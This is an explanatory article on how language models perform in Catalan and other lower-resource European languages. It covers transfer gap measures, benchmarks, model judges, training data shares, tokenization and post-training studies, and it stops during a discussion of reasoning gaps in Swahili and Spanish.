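# Language model performance in Catalan and other lower-resource European languages: gaps in reasoning and judging

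## What is being compared, and why Catalan is a useful case

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. English usually makes up the largest share of the training text, but the models also answer questions in languages that appear in it far less, such as Catalan, Basque and Irish. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer when a model learns an ability mostly from English text, such as finding a fact in a passage or doing arithmetic, and can then use it in another language.

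Language models often do somewhat worse on a task in another language than in English, and the difference between the two scores is called the *transfer gap*. It is mainly a concern for *lower-resource languages*, which have much less digital text, annotated data and test material than English. Languages are lower-resource to different degrees, and Catalan is hard to classify because it falls in the middle of the range.

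### One result, four gaps

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and answers 80% correctly in English and 60% in Catalan. There are at least four ways to report this gap.

| Way of reporting | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 80 − 60 | 20 points |
| Relative loss | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Relative loss, corrected for guessing | (73.3 − 46.7) / 73.3 | 36% |
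| Ratio of errors | 40 / 20 | twice the errors |

A model that picked at random would get 25% right, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects skill. The score corrected for guessing is (score − chance) / (100 − chance), which turns 80% into 55/75, or 73.3%, and 60% into 35/75, or 46.7%. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) rescales scores like this before averaging them across tasks and languages.

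The same scores can make a gap look small or large, depending on the measure. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a large collection of web text, lists raw scores beside scores corrected for guessing. On a four-option reading test in German, two models trained on different text scored 36.6 and 34.2. The weaker model is about 7% behind on the raw scores and 20% behind after the correction (12.3 against 15.4). Correcting for guessing matters most near the bottom of the scale, as in this case. Near the top, the error ratio is more useful. A model that scores 98% in English and 96% in Catalan has a gap of only two points but makes twice as many mistakes in Catalan.

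### Tests, judges and rankings

The difference between two scores is meaningful only if the tests match. A *parallel benchmark* has the same content in every language, usually because translators worked from an English original. A *native benchmark* is originally written in the language tested. Catalan has both kinds. In *The Catalan Language CLUB*, Rodriguez-Penagos, Armentano-Oller and colleagues (2021) describe how they made them. XQuAD-ca is a professional Catalan translation of an existing set of English questions about 240 Wikipedia paragraphs. For ViquiQuAD, native speakers wrote about 15,000 new questions on articles originally written for the Catalan Wikipedia.

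Only a parallel benchmark can yield a transfer gap directly, because a native one has no English score to subtract. But translation alters a test in small ways. In the English version of XQuAD, 57% of the questions ask "what?" and 7% ask "which?". In the Catalan version, 16% ask "què?" (what) and 44% ask "quin?" (which). Rodriguez-Penagos and colleagues attribute this shift to some pronouns having no unambiguous translation. In ViquiQuAD, where Catalan speakers wrote their own questions, only 22% ask "quin?".

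Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text before the final answer. The trace may be in a different language from the question, so a wrong answer in Catalan can follow from reasoning in English.

Summaries, translations and open-ended answers have no answer key, and having people grade them is slow. Researchers therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. In *pointwise scoring*, the judge gives one output a mark on a fixed scale. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million such marks, from 1 to 5, in 27 languages. Most of the texts were *gold references*, human-written outputs that count as correct, so differences in the marks come mainly from the judge and its instructions.

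In *pairwise comparison*, the judge chooses the better of two outputs. Judges can favour whichever output comes first. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), an evaluation of a model called Jev, tests for this by swapping the order and counting how often the same output wins. It also uses parallel data to measure how often a judge's verdict in another language matches its verdict in English.

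Sometimes only the order matters, as when a developer is picking one of ten models. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The usual version is Spearman's rho. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in English and 1, 2, 4, 3 in Catalan, then Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.8.

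Rho depends only on how the models rank, so if every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Catalan than in English, rho would still be 1. The developer could then use the English results to choose a model, but those results would badly overstate how well it would work in Catalan.

### Catalan among its neighbours

Catalan is a Romance language spoken in eastern Spain, Andorra and small parts of France and Italy. The figure of ten million speakers comes from a 2016 report by the advocacy group Plataforma per la Llengua, which counted 10,047,102 speakers and about 13.4 million people who understood the language, according to El Món's *More than 10 million Catalan speakers*. A more recent estimate is 9.2 million speakers, including 4.1 million first-language speakers.

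Catalan has a much smaller share of the web than English or Spanish. The word counts below come from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes a cleaned collection of web pages.

| Language | Words of web text (billions) | English words per word | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,862 | 1 | Germanic |
| Spanish | 322 | 9 | Romance |
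| Catalan | 10 | 286 | Romance |
| Galician | 1.6 | about 1,750 | Romance |
| Basque | 0.78 | about 3,700 | none known |
| Irish | 0.30 | about 9,700 | Celtic |

These ratios vary between collections. Oepen and colleagues' newer, larger collection has more than 700 times as much English as Catalan. That exaggerates the difference, because they removed duplicate pages more thoroughly for Catalan than for English. The Catalan text seems to be clean. Speakers who checked a sample estimated that at most 2% of the documents were in another language. For Asturian, another relative of Spanish, the figure was between 19% and 31%.

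Researchers label Catalan inconsistently. Armengol-Estapé, Carrino and colleagues (2021), in *Are Multilingual Models the Best Choice for Moderately Under-Resourced Languages?*, call it both "moderately under-resourced" and "low-resource". In October 2026 Mehrabi and colleagues put it in a "mid-resource" group with Persian and Arabic. The amount of text varies widely within that group: by the word counts above, Persian has nearly nine times as much web text as Catalan, and Arabic nearly five times as much. The same study's low-resource group consists of 18 African languages, including Yoruba and Wolof. An average over those languages is poor evidence about Catalan, even if Catalan is called low-resource elsewhere.

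Catalan probably also benefits a lot from its close relatives. Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese all have plenty of training text, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues point out that what a model learns from them carries over well to Catalan. Galician has the same advantage, with roughly a sixth as much text as Catalan. Basque has no known relatives, and Irish is closely related only to other Celtic languages, none of which has a large presence on the web.

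Oepen and colleagues find almost the same amount of web text for Basque (3.2 billion tokens) and Galician (3.1 billion). Tokens are the pieces into which a *tokenizer* splits text before a model reads it. If a model does much better in Galician than in Basque, the amount of web text is unlikely to be the whole reason.

Catalan also has unusual public backing. The Catalan government launched the Aina project with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to produce text collections and models of the language. According to the center's *Neix ‘AINA’, el projecte del Govern*, the aim is to make it easy for companies to build voice assistants, translators and chatbots in Catalan. The center's *El BSC rebrà 12 milions de la Generalitat* reports that the government later committed a further 12 million euros to continue the work to 2026. *Català digital* (2026), a survey by Accent Obert, the foundation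 that runs the .cat internet domain, found that by February 2026 all twelve of the main chatbots could converse in written Catalan, although only four listed it as a supported language.

Catalan is a favourable case because it has close relatives and a decent supply of text and tests. A gap that shows up in Catalan will therefore probably be at least as large in Basque or Irish, but a model that does fine in Catalan might still do badly in Irish.

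### The starting point in 2021

Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero (2021) took the first close look at a very large model in Catalan, in *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models*. They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and about 0.018%, or 35 million words, were Catalan.

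GPT-3 answered the XQuAD-ca questions one at a time. Each prompt contained the question, its passage and an instruction in Catalan, but no solved examples (a "zero-shot" test). The main measure was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "308" and the model writes "308 punts", half of its words are right and it includes every word of the correct answer, so the F1 is 67%. Exact match, a stricter measure, would give it zero.

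| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 38.43 | 17.74 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 16.66 | 5.00 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 10.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 5.26 | 0.38 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 67.10 | 46.42 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 67.15 | 46.51 |

The last two rows show much smaller multilingual models that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on Catalan questions and answers. GPT-3 had no such fine-tuning, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. It doesn't measure a transfer gap either, since the researchers didn't run the English version of the test.

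The paper focuses more on the climb from 5 to 38. All four versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same small amount of Catalan, so the improvement had to come from size, and the paper concludes that transfer from English grows steeply as models grow. That seems right, but larger models also get better at English, and without English scores we can't tell whether Catalan was catching up.

Nine people also rated a mix of sentences from GPT-3 and from Catalan news for fluency and correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3's sentences averaged a little over 3.8, compared with 4.49 for the news sentences. The worst 13% of GPT-3's sentences contained gibberish, often a mixture of Catalan and English.

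The other question in 2021 was whether Catalan needed its own model, since a multilingual model could apply much of what it learned from Spanish and French. To test this, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained BERTa, a small model, on 1.77 billion tokens of carefully cleaned text, all in Catalan. BERTa labels text and extracts answers from it, but can't hold a conversation. Its tokenizer, built for Catalan, split the average sentence into 34 tokens, compared with 41 for mBERT's and 39 for XLM-RoBERTa's.

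The Catalan Language Understanding Benchmark (CLUB), built to compare the models, includes tagging parts of speech, finding names, sorting news articles by topic, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering questions from a passage. A later addition of more than 20,000 sentence pairs tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Native speakers who worked as translators, editors, philologists or linguists annotated the new material.

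BERTa scored modestly higher than the multilingual models on most CLUB tasks. It scored 74.16 on news classification and 79.73 on sentence similarity, compared with 71.68 and 76.34 for the better multilingual model on each task. On ViquiQuAD, the native Catalan question set, it only tied with mBERT at 86.97, and its score fell to 86.50 when the researchers removed sentences that also appeared in the tests from its training text. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on about as much Catalan as BERTa but still did worse, and the researchers attributed this to the quality of the data cleaning.

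That makes a decent case for Catalan-only models of this size and type, and a later result supports it. *MrBERT* (2026) reports that a Catalan version with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 85.49 on CLUB and beat the multilingual model it came from, which is twice as large. Evidence about the chatbots that people now use has to come from other tests.

### Three views of the gap

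One view is that English-heavy training causes the gap. Accent Obert argues along these lines, warning that models with little Catalan to learn from write a flatter Catalan full of borrowed turns of phrase. A second view, common among people who build benchmarks, is that flawed tests create the gap or hide it. Oepen and colleagues share this concern; they favour tasks created in the language itself and found their Basque and Galician tasks unsuitable for tracking a model's progress. A third view is that the gap is now small enough for English results to serve as a guide. Anyone who recommends a way of prompting model judges based only on English benchmarks implicitly relies on this view, and Mehrabi and colleagues criticise that practice.

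## The view that English-heavy training causes the gap

People who hold this view think models do worse in Catalan because developers train them mostly on English. Villegas Montserrat (2023), of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, observed in *El projecte AINA, la IA i les tecnologies del llenguatge* that most large models already handled many languages but were substantially more capable in English.

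Cuesta (2026), in *La IA en el futur de les llengües europees no hegemòniques*, attributes the gap to a shortage of digital text. He treats "low-resource" as a technical label that has little to do with the number of speakers. Burmese and Swahili have many speakers but still count as low-resource, while Catalan has partly shed the label because the Aina project produced so much data. Cuesta sees the gap as existing inequalities between languages being reproduced, rather than as a technical fault, because systems that learn from data do worse where there is less of it.

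After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This stage, called post-training, also focuses on English. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) at the HiTZ Center in the Basque Country write that this focus has widened the gap.

### How much Catalan a model reads

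Most developers don't publish how much text they used in each language, though Meta has partly done so for Llama 3. According to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were in languages other than English. GPT-3's share was about the same, at 7%.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center gives far more detail about its own models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers versions with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, all trained from scratch on 35 European languages and computer code. The center released the largest as ALIA. It trained the two smaller models on 12.9 trillion tokens each and planned to train the largest on about 9 trillion.

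The team used sampling weights to count every Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque document twice and to include only half of the code. The shares before weighting in this table were calculated by dividing out these weights.

| Language | Words after weighting (billions) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 939 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Spanish | 373 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Catalan | 39 | 0.90% | 1.74% |
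| Galician | 7.2 | 0.17% | 0.32% |
| Basque | 5.0 | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| Irish | 0.16 | 0.007% | 0.007% |

Weighting reduced the ratio of English to Catalan words in the corpus from 48 to 1 to 24 to 1. But it increased the share of Spanish by the same factor as Catalan, so the corpus still had more than nine Spanish words for each Catalan word.

A small share lowers a score because a model learns by adjusting its parameters slightly after each prediction. Words, facts and constructions that it rarely meets get few adjustments. Showing it the same documents again helps, but less each time. Longpre and colleagues, whose study draws on 774 training runs, model this with a formula for "effective" data. If a language has U different tokens and the model reads D tokens in total, with repeats, the effective amount is

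U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition stops paying. With λ at 1, to take an easy number, reading everything twice is worth 1.63 readings of fresh text, four times is worth 1.95, and no amount of rereading is worth more than 2. Salamandra's 12.9 trillion tokens are several times the size of its corpus, so the model must have read the same Catalan many times over. Doubling the weight of Catalan therefore gained the team less than doubling the amount of Catalan would have.

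The weights also applied only to the main part of training. In a final phase, the team trained the model on 315 billion tokens of higher-quality text, 55.5% of which came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. English therefore made up a larger share of the final phase than of the main part.

### Sharing one model among many languages

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and all its languages share them. When Alexis Conneau and colleagues built XLM-RoBERTa, they found that adding languages helped up to a point and then made results worse, especially in languages with plenty of text. They called this the "curse of multilinguality".

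Longpre and colleagues put numbers on the curse by training models on different numbers of languages. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and fitted this equation:

loss = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other letters are fitted constants, of which φ and ψ matter for the curse. Because φ is positive, at 0.11, each added language takes up some capacity and raises the loss. The value of ψ is −0.04, which means that each language needs a little less text of its own when others are present.

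By this equation, a model that covers four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language. Training compute grows with model size times the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8. The penalty for adding languages is mild, and the researchers found that it weakens as models grow.

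There are two reasons not to apply the equation directly to Catalan. It assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text, but the shares are far from equal in Salamandra and Llama. A lower loss also doesn't reliably lead to more correct answers on a test.

The same study also measured which languages help each other. To test whether Spanish helps Catalan, for example, one would train a model on 42 billion tokens of Catalan alone, then train a second model on half Catalan and half Spanish until it reached the same loss. If Spanish neither helped nor hurt, the second model would need 84 billion tokens. The transfer score is the number of tokens saved relative to 84 billion, divided by 42 billion. A mixed model that needed 63 billion tokens would score 0.5, and one that needed 105 billion would score −0.5. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others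 from related training signals.

Training on Spanish, Catalan or Portuguese improves performance in the other two, which is unusual. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so training on one language typically hurts performance in the other more than it helps, at least in models with 2 billion parameters. English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13.

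The evidence fits a shortage of Catalan training text better than an excess of English. English text is often among the most useful substitutes for Catalan text, so removing English without adding Catalan might well make a model worse at Catalan.

### Splitting Catalan into tokens

Tokenizers also learn from text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary is full. If most of the text is English, most of the joins produce English words, and Catalan words stay split into fragments.

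According to 2021 figures, BERTa's tokenizer uses 34 tokens per Catalan sentence and mBERT's uses 41. Salamandra's two smaller models can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, which is about 240 sentences at BERTa's rate and just under 200 at mBERT's. Companies usually charge for models by the token, so a text that would cost €100 to process with BERTa's tokenizer would cost about €121 with mBERT's. Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies, which should shrink the difference. Llama's vocabulary, for example, grew from about 32,000 tokens in its early versions to 128,000 in Llama 3.

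Developers can fix much of this. The Salamandra team gave its tokenizer a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and trained it on equal amounts of text, about 93 million words per language. Compared with a tokenizer trained on text in its natural proportions, it split Basque into far fewer pieces and English and Spanish into only slightly more. Galician did worse because it had benefited from the large amount of Portuguese text, which the equal shares reduced.

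But a large vocabulary uses many of a model's parameters. Salamandra stores one table for the tokens it reads and another for those it writes. Based on the dimensions in *Salamandra Technical Report*, the two tables contain 1.05 billion parameters in the smallest model (47% of the total) and 2.1 billion in the 7-billion-parameter model (27%). Encoding Catalan in fewer tokens therefore takes up capacity that a small model could have used for something else.

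The case that tokenizers lower Catalan scores is much weaker than the case that they make Catalan slower and more expensive to process. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual vocabularies and training mixtures made learning less efficient, but the effect was largest for English, so it doesn't explain why models do better in English. They also suspect that shared word pieces are one of the main ways that training on one language improves performance in another. If so, splitting Catalan into pieces that it shares with Spanish may even improve its scores.

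### Post-training mostly in English

Even Salamandra, which the Catalan government helped to fund through the Aina project, was trained to follow instructions mostly with English examples. Of the 272,869 requests with good answers that its developers used, about 67% were in English, 15% in Spanish and 13% in Catalan. The developers also tried adding every open instruction set they could find for the model's 35 languages, but results in their target languages got worse. Adding a small amount of material in other Iberian languages did help.

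Sainz and colleagues ran the most careful test of what this stage does to a smaller language. They started with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, a version they had trained further on Basque, and Meta's own version with English post-training. To each they could add any combination of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions, or none of them. This gave 24 possibilities, or 18 after excluding six that would have repeated training the model had already had.

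The Basque text contained about 3.5 billion tokens. To keep a stronger model's knowledge out of the experiment, the researchers had Meta's version of Llama write the English instructions, then had their own Basque version translate them.

The researchers gave the models standard tests and ran an "arena", in which about 1,680 Basque speakers submitted requests and chose between two models' answers. They turned the 12,890 choices into ratings, where higher is better. The table shows Meta's version before and after the researchers trained it further. All rows except the last give the percentage of correct answers in Basque.

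| Test | Meta's version | With Basque text and English instructions | With Basque text and Basque instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages (Belebele) | 73.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| General trivia (BertaQA, global) | 67.1 | 74.6 | 73.5 |
| Trivia about Basque culture (BertaQA, local) | 45.0 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| Command of Basque (EusProficiency) | 34.1 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 45.6 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
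| Average of nine tests | 50.8 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Arena rating | 722 | 1038 | 1050 |

Basque text made the biggest difference. In models trained without Basque instructions, it added up to 12 points on the tests and more than 300 in the arena. Most of the improvement was in local knowledge and command of the language, with less in reading and mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if a model learns to reason mostly from English and needs Basque text to learn what only Basque text contains.

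The language of the instructions mattered much less. Including instructions in either language added nearly 100 arena points, probably because they kept the model from forgetting how to follow requests while it learned Basque.

Meta's version was the best starting point, which is the result most relevant to the complaint about post-training. Models that began with English post-training beat those that learned instructions and Basque together, and teaching Basque first made no measurable difference. So English post-training helps in Basque, but it could still widen the gap by helping English more, which seems to be what Sainz and colleagues mean.

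The Salamandra team's results allow a rough check of that. They cover five model families, before and after post-training, on Belebele, a test with the same four-option questions in each language. Each figure below is the English score minus the Catalan or Basque score, in percentage points.

| Model | Catalan, before | Catalan, after | Basque, before | Basque, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 5.2 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
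| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 5.6 | 25.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 10.2 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 5.1 | 8.2 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| Salamandra 7B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 10.7 |

The gap grew in some models and shrank in others, and the largest change was a narrowing in Llama's Basque results. It's hard to find a general widening here, though the test measures only reading, and with only 900 questions, changes of a point or two don't mean much.

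A gap can also narrow because English scores fall. When Sainz and colleagues trained Meta's version on Basque, it got worse at English and Spanish, and the drop in English accounted for part of the narrowing.

### Spanish as a help and a hindrance

Transfer from Spanish is probably the main reason models do better in Catalan than its share of the training text would suggest, but a model can also carry over Spanish usage that is wrong in Catalan.

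Researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, led by Thomas Brochhagen, tested this view on prepositions. Ara's *I have seen the professor* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in the journal *Linguamática*. The team gave six models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, 160 sentences covering eight grammatical structures. In "I have seen the professor", Spanish puts a preposition before the person ("he visto al profesor"), but standard Catalan normally doesn't ("he vist el professor").

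Multilingual models made mistakes because of Spanish influence in 55% of cases. They made mistakes for other reasons in 4% of cases, such as writing "propens d'enfadar-me" (prone to getting angry), where Catalan requires "a" instead of "de". Models trained on one language made mistakes in 27% of cases.

The researchers chose structures that often cause doubt, so the 55% doesn't measure how many of a chatbot's Catalan sentences contain an error. The figures are also approximate because they come from only 160 sentences. But the difference between 55% and 4% is too large to be explained by chance, and it fits Accent Obert's complaint about borrowed turns of phrase. The 27% also suggests that some of these forms are common in Catalan text written by people, since a model with no Spanish must have learned them somewhere.

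Most of the tests in this section would not detect such errors, because a model that writes "he vist al professor" can still pick the right answer about a passage or solve a sum. Spanish training data may therefore raise a model's Catalan scores on reading and reasoning while making its written Catalan less correct.

### What the amount of text fails to explain

More training text in a language does not always make a model clearly better in it. Salamandra was trained on more than nine times as much Spanish as Catalan, but the 7-billion-parameter version performed about equally well in both before post-training. It scored 53.8 in Catalan and 51.6 in Spanish on Belebele, 75.5 and 74.3 at choosing the right ending for a story, and 84.0 and 86.0 on a test of everyday cause and effect. Transfer from Spanish to Catalan would explain this, and so would diminishing returns once a model has been trained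 on enough text in a language.

Galician and Basque make a better test, because Oepen and colleagues found almost the same amount of web text for each. On Belebele, where random guessing scores 25, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.9 in Galician and 61.6 in Basque. Mistral 7B scored 68.1 and 36.1. Much of the difference is probably due to Galician's close relationship to other languages.

But a model can still score well in a language with no relatives. Gemma-2 9B, a Google model only slightly larger than the Llama model, scored 86.3 in Galician and 80.8 in Basque. Google trained it partly to imitate a larger model, which may have helped. In Basque, Gemma scored 45 points higher than Mistral. That is many times the gap between English and Catalan in either model, so a Basque speaker gains more from choosing Gemma over Mistral than a Catalan speaker would from closing that gap.

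A chatbot can fail to answer in Catalan even when its model knows the language. When Meta added its chatbot to WhatsApp in 2025, people who wrote to it in Catalan saw an answer in Catalan for a fraction of a second before the chatbot deleted it and replied that it didn't yet understand the language. Ara's *WhatsApp AI refuses to respond in Catalan (despite knowing it)* (2025) notes that the deleted answers were usually correct enough. More training text wouldn't have fixed this problem, which looks like a restriction that Meta had placed on the product.

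### Do models built for Catalan do better?

If a shortage of Catalan training data causes the gap, a model trained on more Catalan should do better in Catalan than a general model of the same size. The table compares four models' performance in Catalan before post-training. FLOR is an earlier model that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center adapted to Catalan. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

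| Task in Catalan | Salamandra 7B | FLOR 6.3B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a story's ending | 75.5 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| Everyday cause and effect | 84.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 71.3 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 30.6 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| Questions on texts (CatalanQA) | 82.6 | 73.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Reading passages (Belebele) | 53.8 | 28.6 | 86.9 | 80.7 |
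| School mathematics | 8 | 0 | 22 | 10 |

Salamandra beats Llama on everyday reasoning and translation, and it roughly matches Gemma. It is far behind both on Belebele and well behind Gemma in mathematics. Salamandra also scored only 57.3 on the English version of Belebele, where Gemma scored 92.1, so its weakness on that test isn't specific to Catalan. The team attributes the mathematics results to a lack of specialized training, and even an unfinished version of the 40-billion-parameter model solved only 11% of the Catalan problems.

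Salamandra also shows that a small gap can be misleading. Its Belebele score drops 3.6 points from English to Catalan, while Gemma's drops 5.2. After correction for guessing, though, Salamandra loses 11% of its English score and Gemma loses 8%. Gemma is the better choice for reading Catalan however the gap is measured, since it gets 87% of the questions right.

The specialist does better on grammar. In one test, models judge whether Catalan sentences are acceptable, and their answers are scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. After post-training, Salamandra 7B scored 0.31, Gemma 0.29, Llama 0.14 and Mistral 0.07. Training on extra Catalan text seems to improve a model's Catalan, though here too Gemma comes close without being built for the language.

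Training a strong general model further may be the more promising approach. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. Starting from a multilingual model was usually better with fewer than 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. Before weighting, Salamandra's corpus had about 20 billion words of Catalan and 2.5 billion of Basque, so training a model on either language alone would mean repeating the same text many times to reach 283 billion tokens.

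The Barcelona and HiTZ results in Basque can be compared directly, because both groups tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same three Basque exams and got scores within about a point of each other. After post-training, Salamandra 7B scored 43.9 for command of Basque, 50.4 on trivia and 46.0 on public-service exams. HiTZ's adapted Llama, with English instructions, scored 52.8, 61.1 and 56.0. It had the advantage of starting from a stronger model, which is largely why the method is used.

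Sainz and colleagues applied the same method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Its average score in Basque rose from 68.1 to 77.5, compared with 81.5 for GPT-4o and 85.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the commercial models of the time. The adapted model beat GPT-4o on Basque culture, by 77.7 to 74.8, and narrowly in mathematics. Basque speakers rated its language about as highly as that of the two commercial models, but GPT-4o was ahead in the overall ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much Basque text they used to train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead came from Basque text and how much from a stronger underlying model.

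## Whether models fail at reading, reasoning or answering

Suppose a question in Catalan says that a train leaves at "dos quarts de cinc" and takes 40 minutes, and asks when it arrives. The phrase literally means "two quarters of five", but Catalan speakers use it for half past four. A model that takes it to mean half past five will answer ten past six instead of ten past five, even if its arithmetic is correct.

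To answer a test question correctly, a model has to understand it, solve it and express the solution. A test score shows only the combined result. Suppose a model understands 95% of the questions in Catalan, solves 90% of those it understands, and expresses 98% of its solutions properly. It gets 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 84%, right. In English it might understand 99%, solve the same 90% and express every solution properly, which gives 0.99 × 0.90 × 1.00, or 89%. The five-point transfer gap comes entirely from understanding the questions and expressing the solutions, since the model reasons equally well in both languages.

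The remedy depends on which step fails. Translating the question into English helps a model that misreads Catalan, but not one that reads it well and reasons badly. Several teams have run experiments that separate the steps, but none used Catalan. The closest languages they covered are Spanish, French and Italian, and one team worked in Basque. The conclusions about Catalan below are therefore mostly inferred from results in other languages.

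### English in the middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied this conversion after each layer. This method, known as the logit lens, gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

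"Do Llamas Work in English?" applied the logit lens, a method that turns a model's intermediate layers into next-token probabilities, to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) with the translation missing. The test used only words whose Chinese translation and English equivalent were each a single token, so that the probability of each could be tracked from layer to layer.

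In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. English also came first when the models had to fill in a missing word in a sentence, and when the answers were in German, French or Russian.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to others because the model has read so much English. On this account, the middle layers contain something like the idea of a flower, and "flower" is the nearest word. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates into English, reasons, and translates back, even though it appears to. Most of the information in the middle layers has little bearing on the next word, and the logit lens can't detect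 it.

Later work supports a shared but English-leaning space. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) cites Yiran Zhao and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion, and Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, who found the same bias with inputs other than text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models made to reason in Japanese, reports that Weixiang Zhao and colleagues improved multilingual reasoning by removing the language-specific components from a model's internal processing. That's stronger evidence than observing the layers, because it suggests that these components interfere with reasoning.

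None of this shows that English in the middle layers causes wrong answers in Catalan. Wendler and colleagues' tasks had one-word answers, and Llama 2 was trained on far more English than any other language. A model trained on a more even mix of languages, such as Salamandra, may use English less in those layers.

### Supplying the English question

Models that write a reasoning trace often begin by restating the question in English, which makes the reading step partly visible. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used these restatements to measure how much of the gap comes from each step in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*

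One study tested understanding by starting each reasoning trace with a sentence containing a correct English version of the question, then letting the model continue. It attributed any improvement to fixing a failure of understanding. To test the answering step, it took the answer from the trace instead of the final response, in case the model had found the right answer but misstated it in the response. It attributed the rest of the performance gap to reasoning.

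Swahili is the clearest example. On 125 school-level mathematics problems, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. The Swahili score rose to 88.0% when the model was given the English question, to only 31.7% when the answer was taken from its reasoning trace, and to 90.1% with both changes.

The two repairs may overlap, so Kang and colleagues averaged the effect of each with and without the other. For understanding, the average of 88.0 − 29.3 and 90.1 − 31.7 is about 58.6 points, or 87% of the Swahili gap. Answering accounts for 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

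The results look different in Spanish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the same problems for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | English | Spanish | Spanish, English supplied | Swahili | Swahili, English supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
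| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 73.3 | 92.0 |

With 125 questions, each is worth 0.8 points, so the Spanish gaps in the three larger models amount to only two or three questions. In Swahili, the gap is very large in the smallest model and shrinks quickly as models get larger, mainly because larger models read Swahili better.

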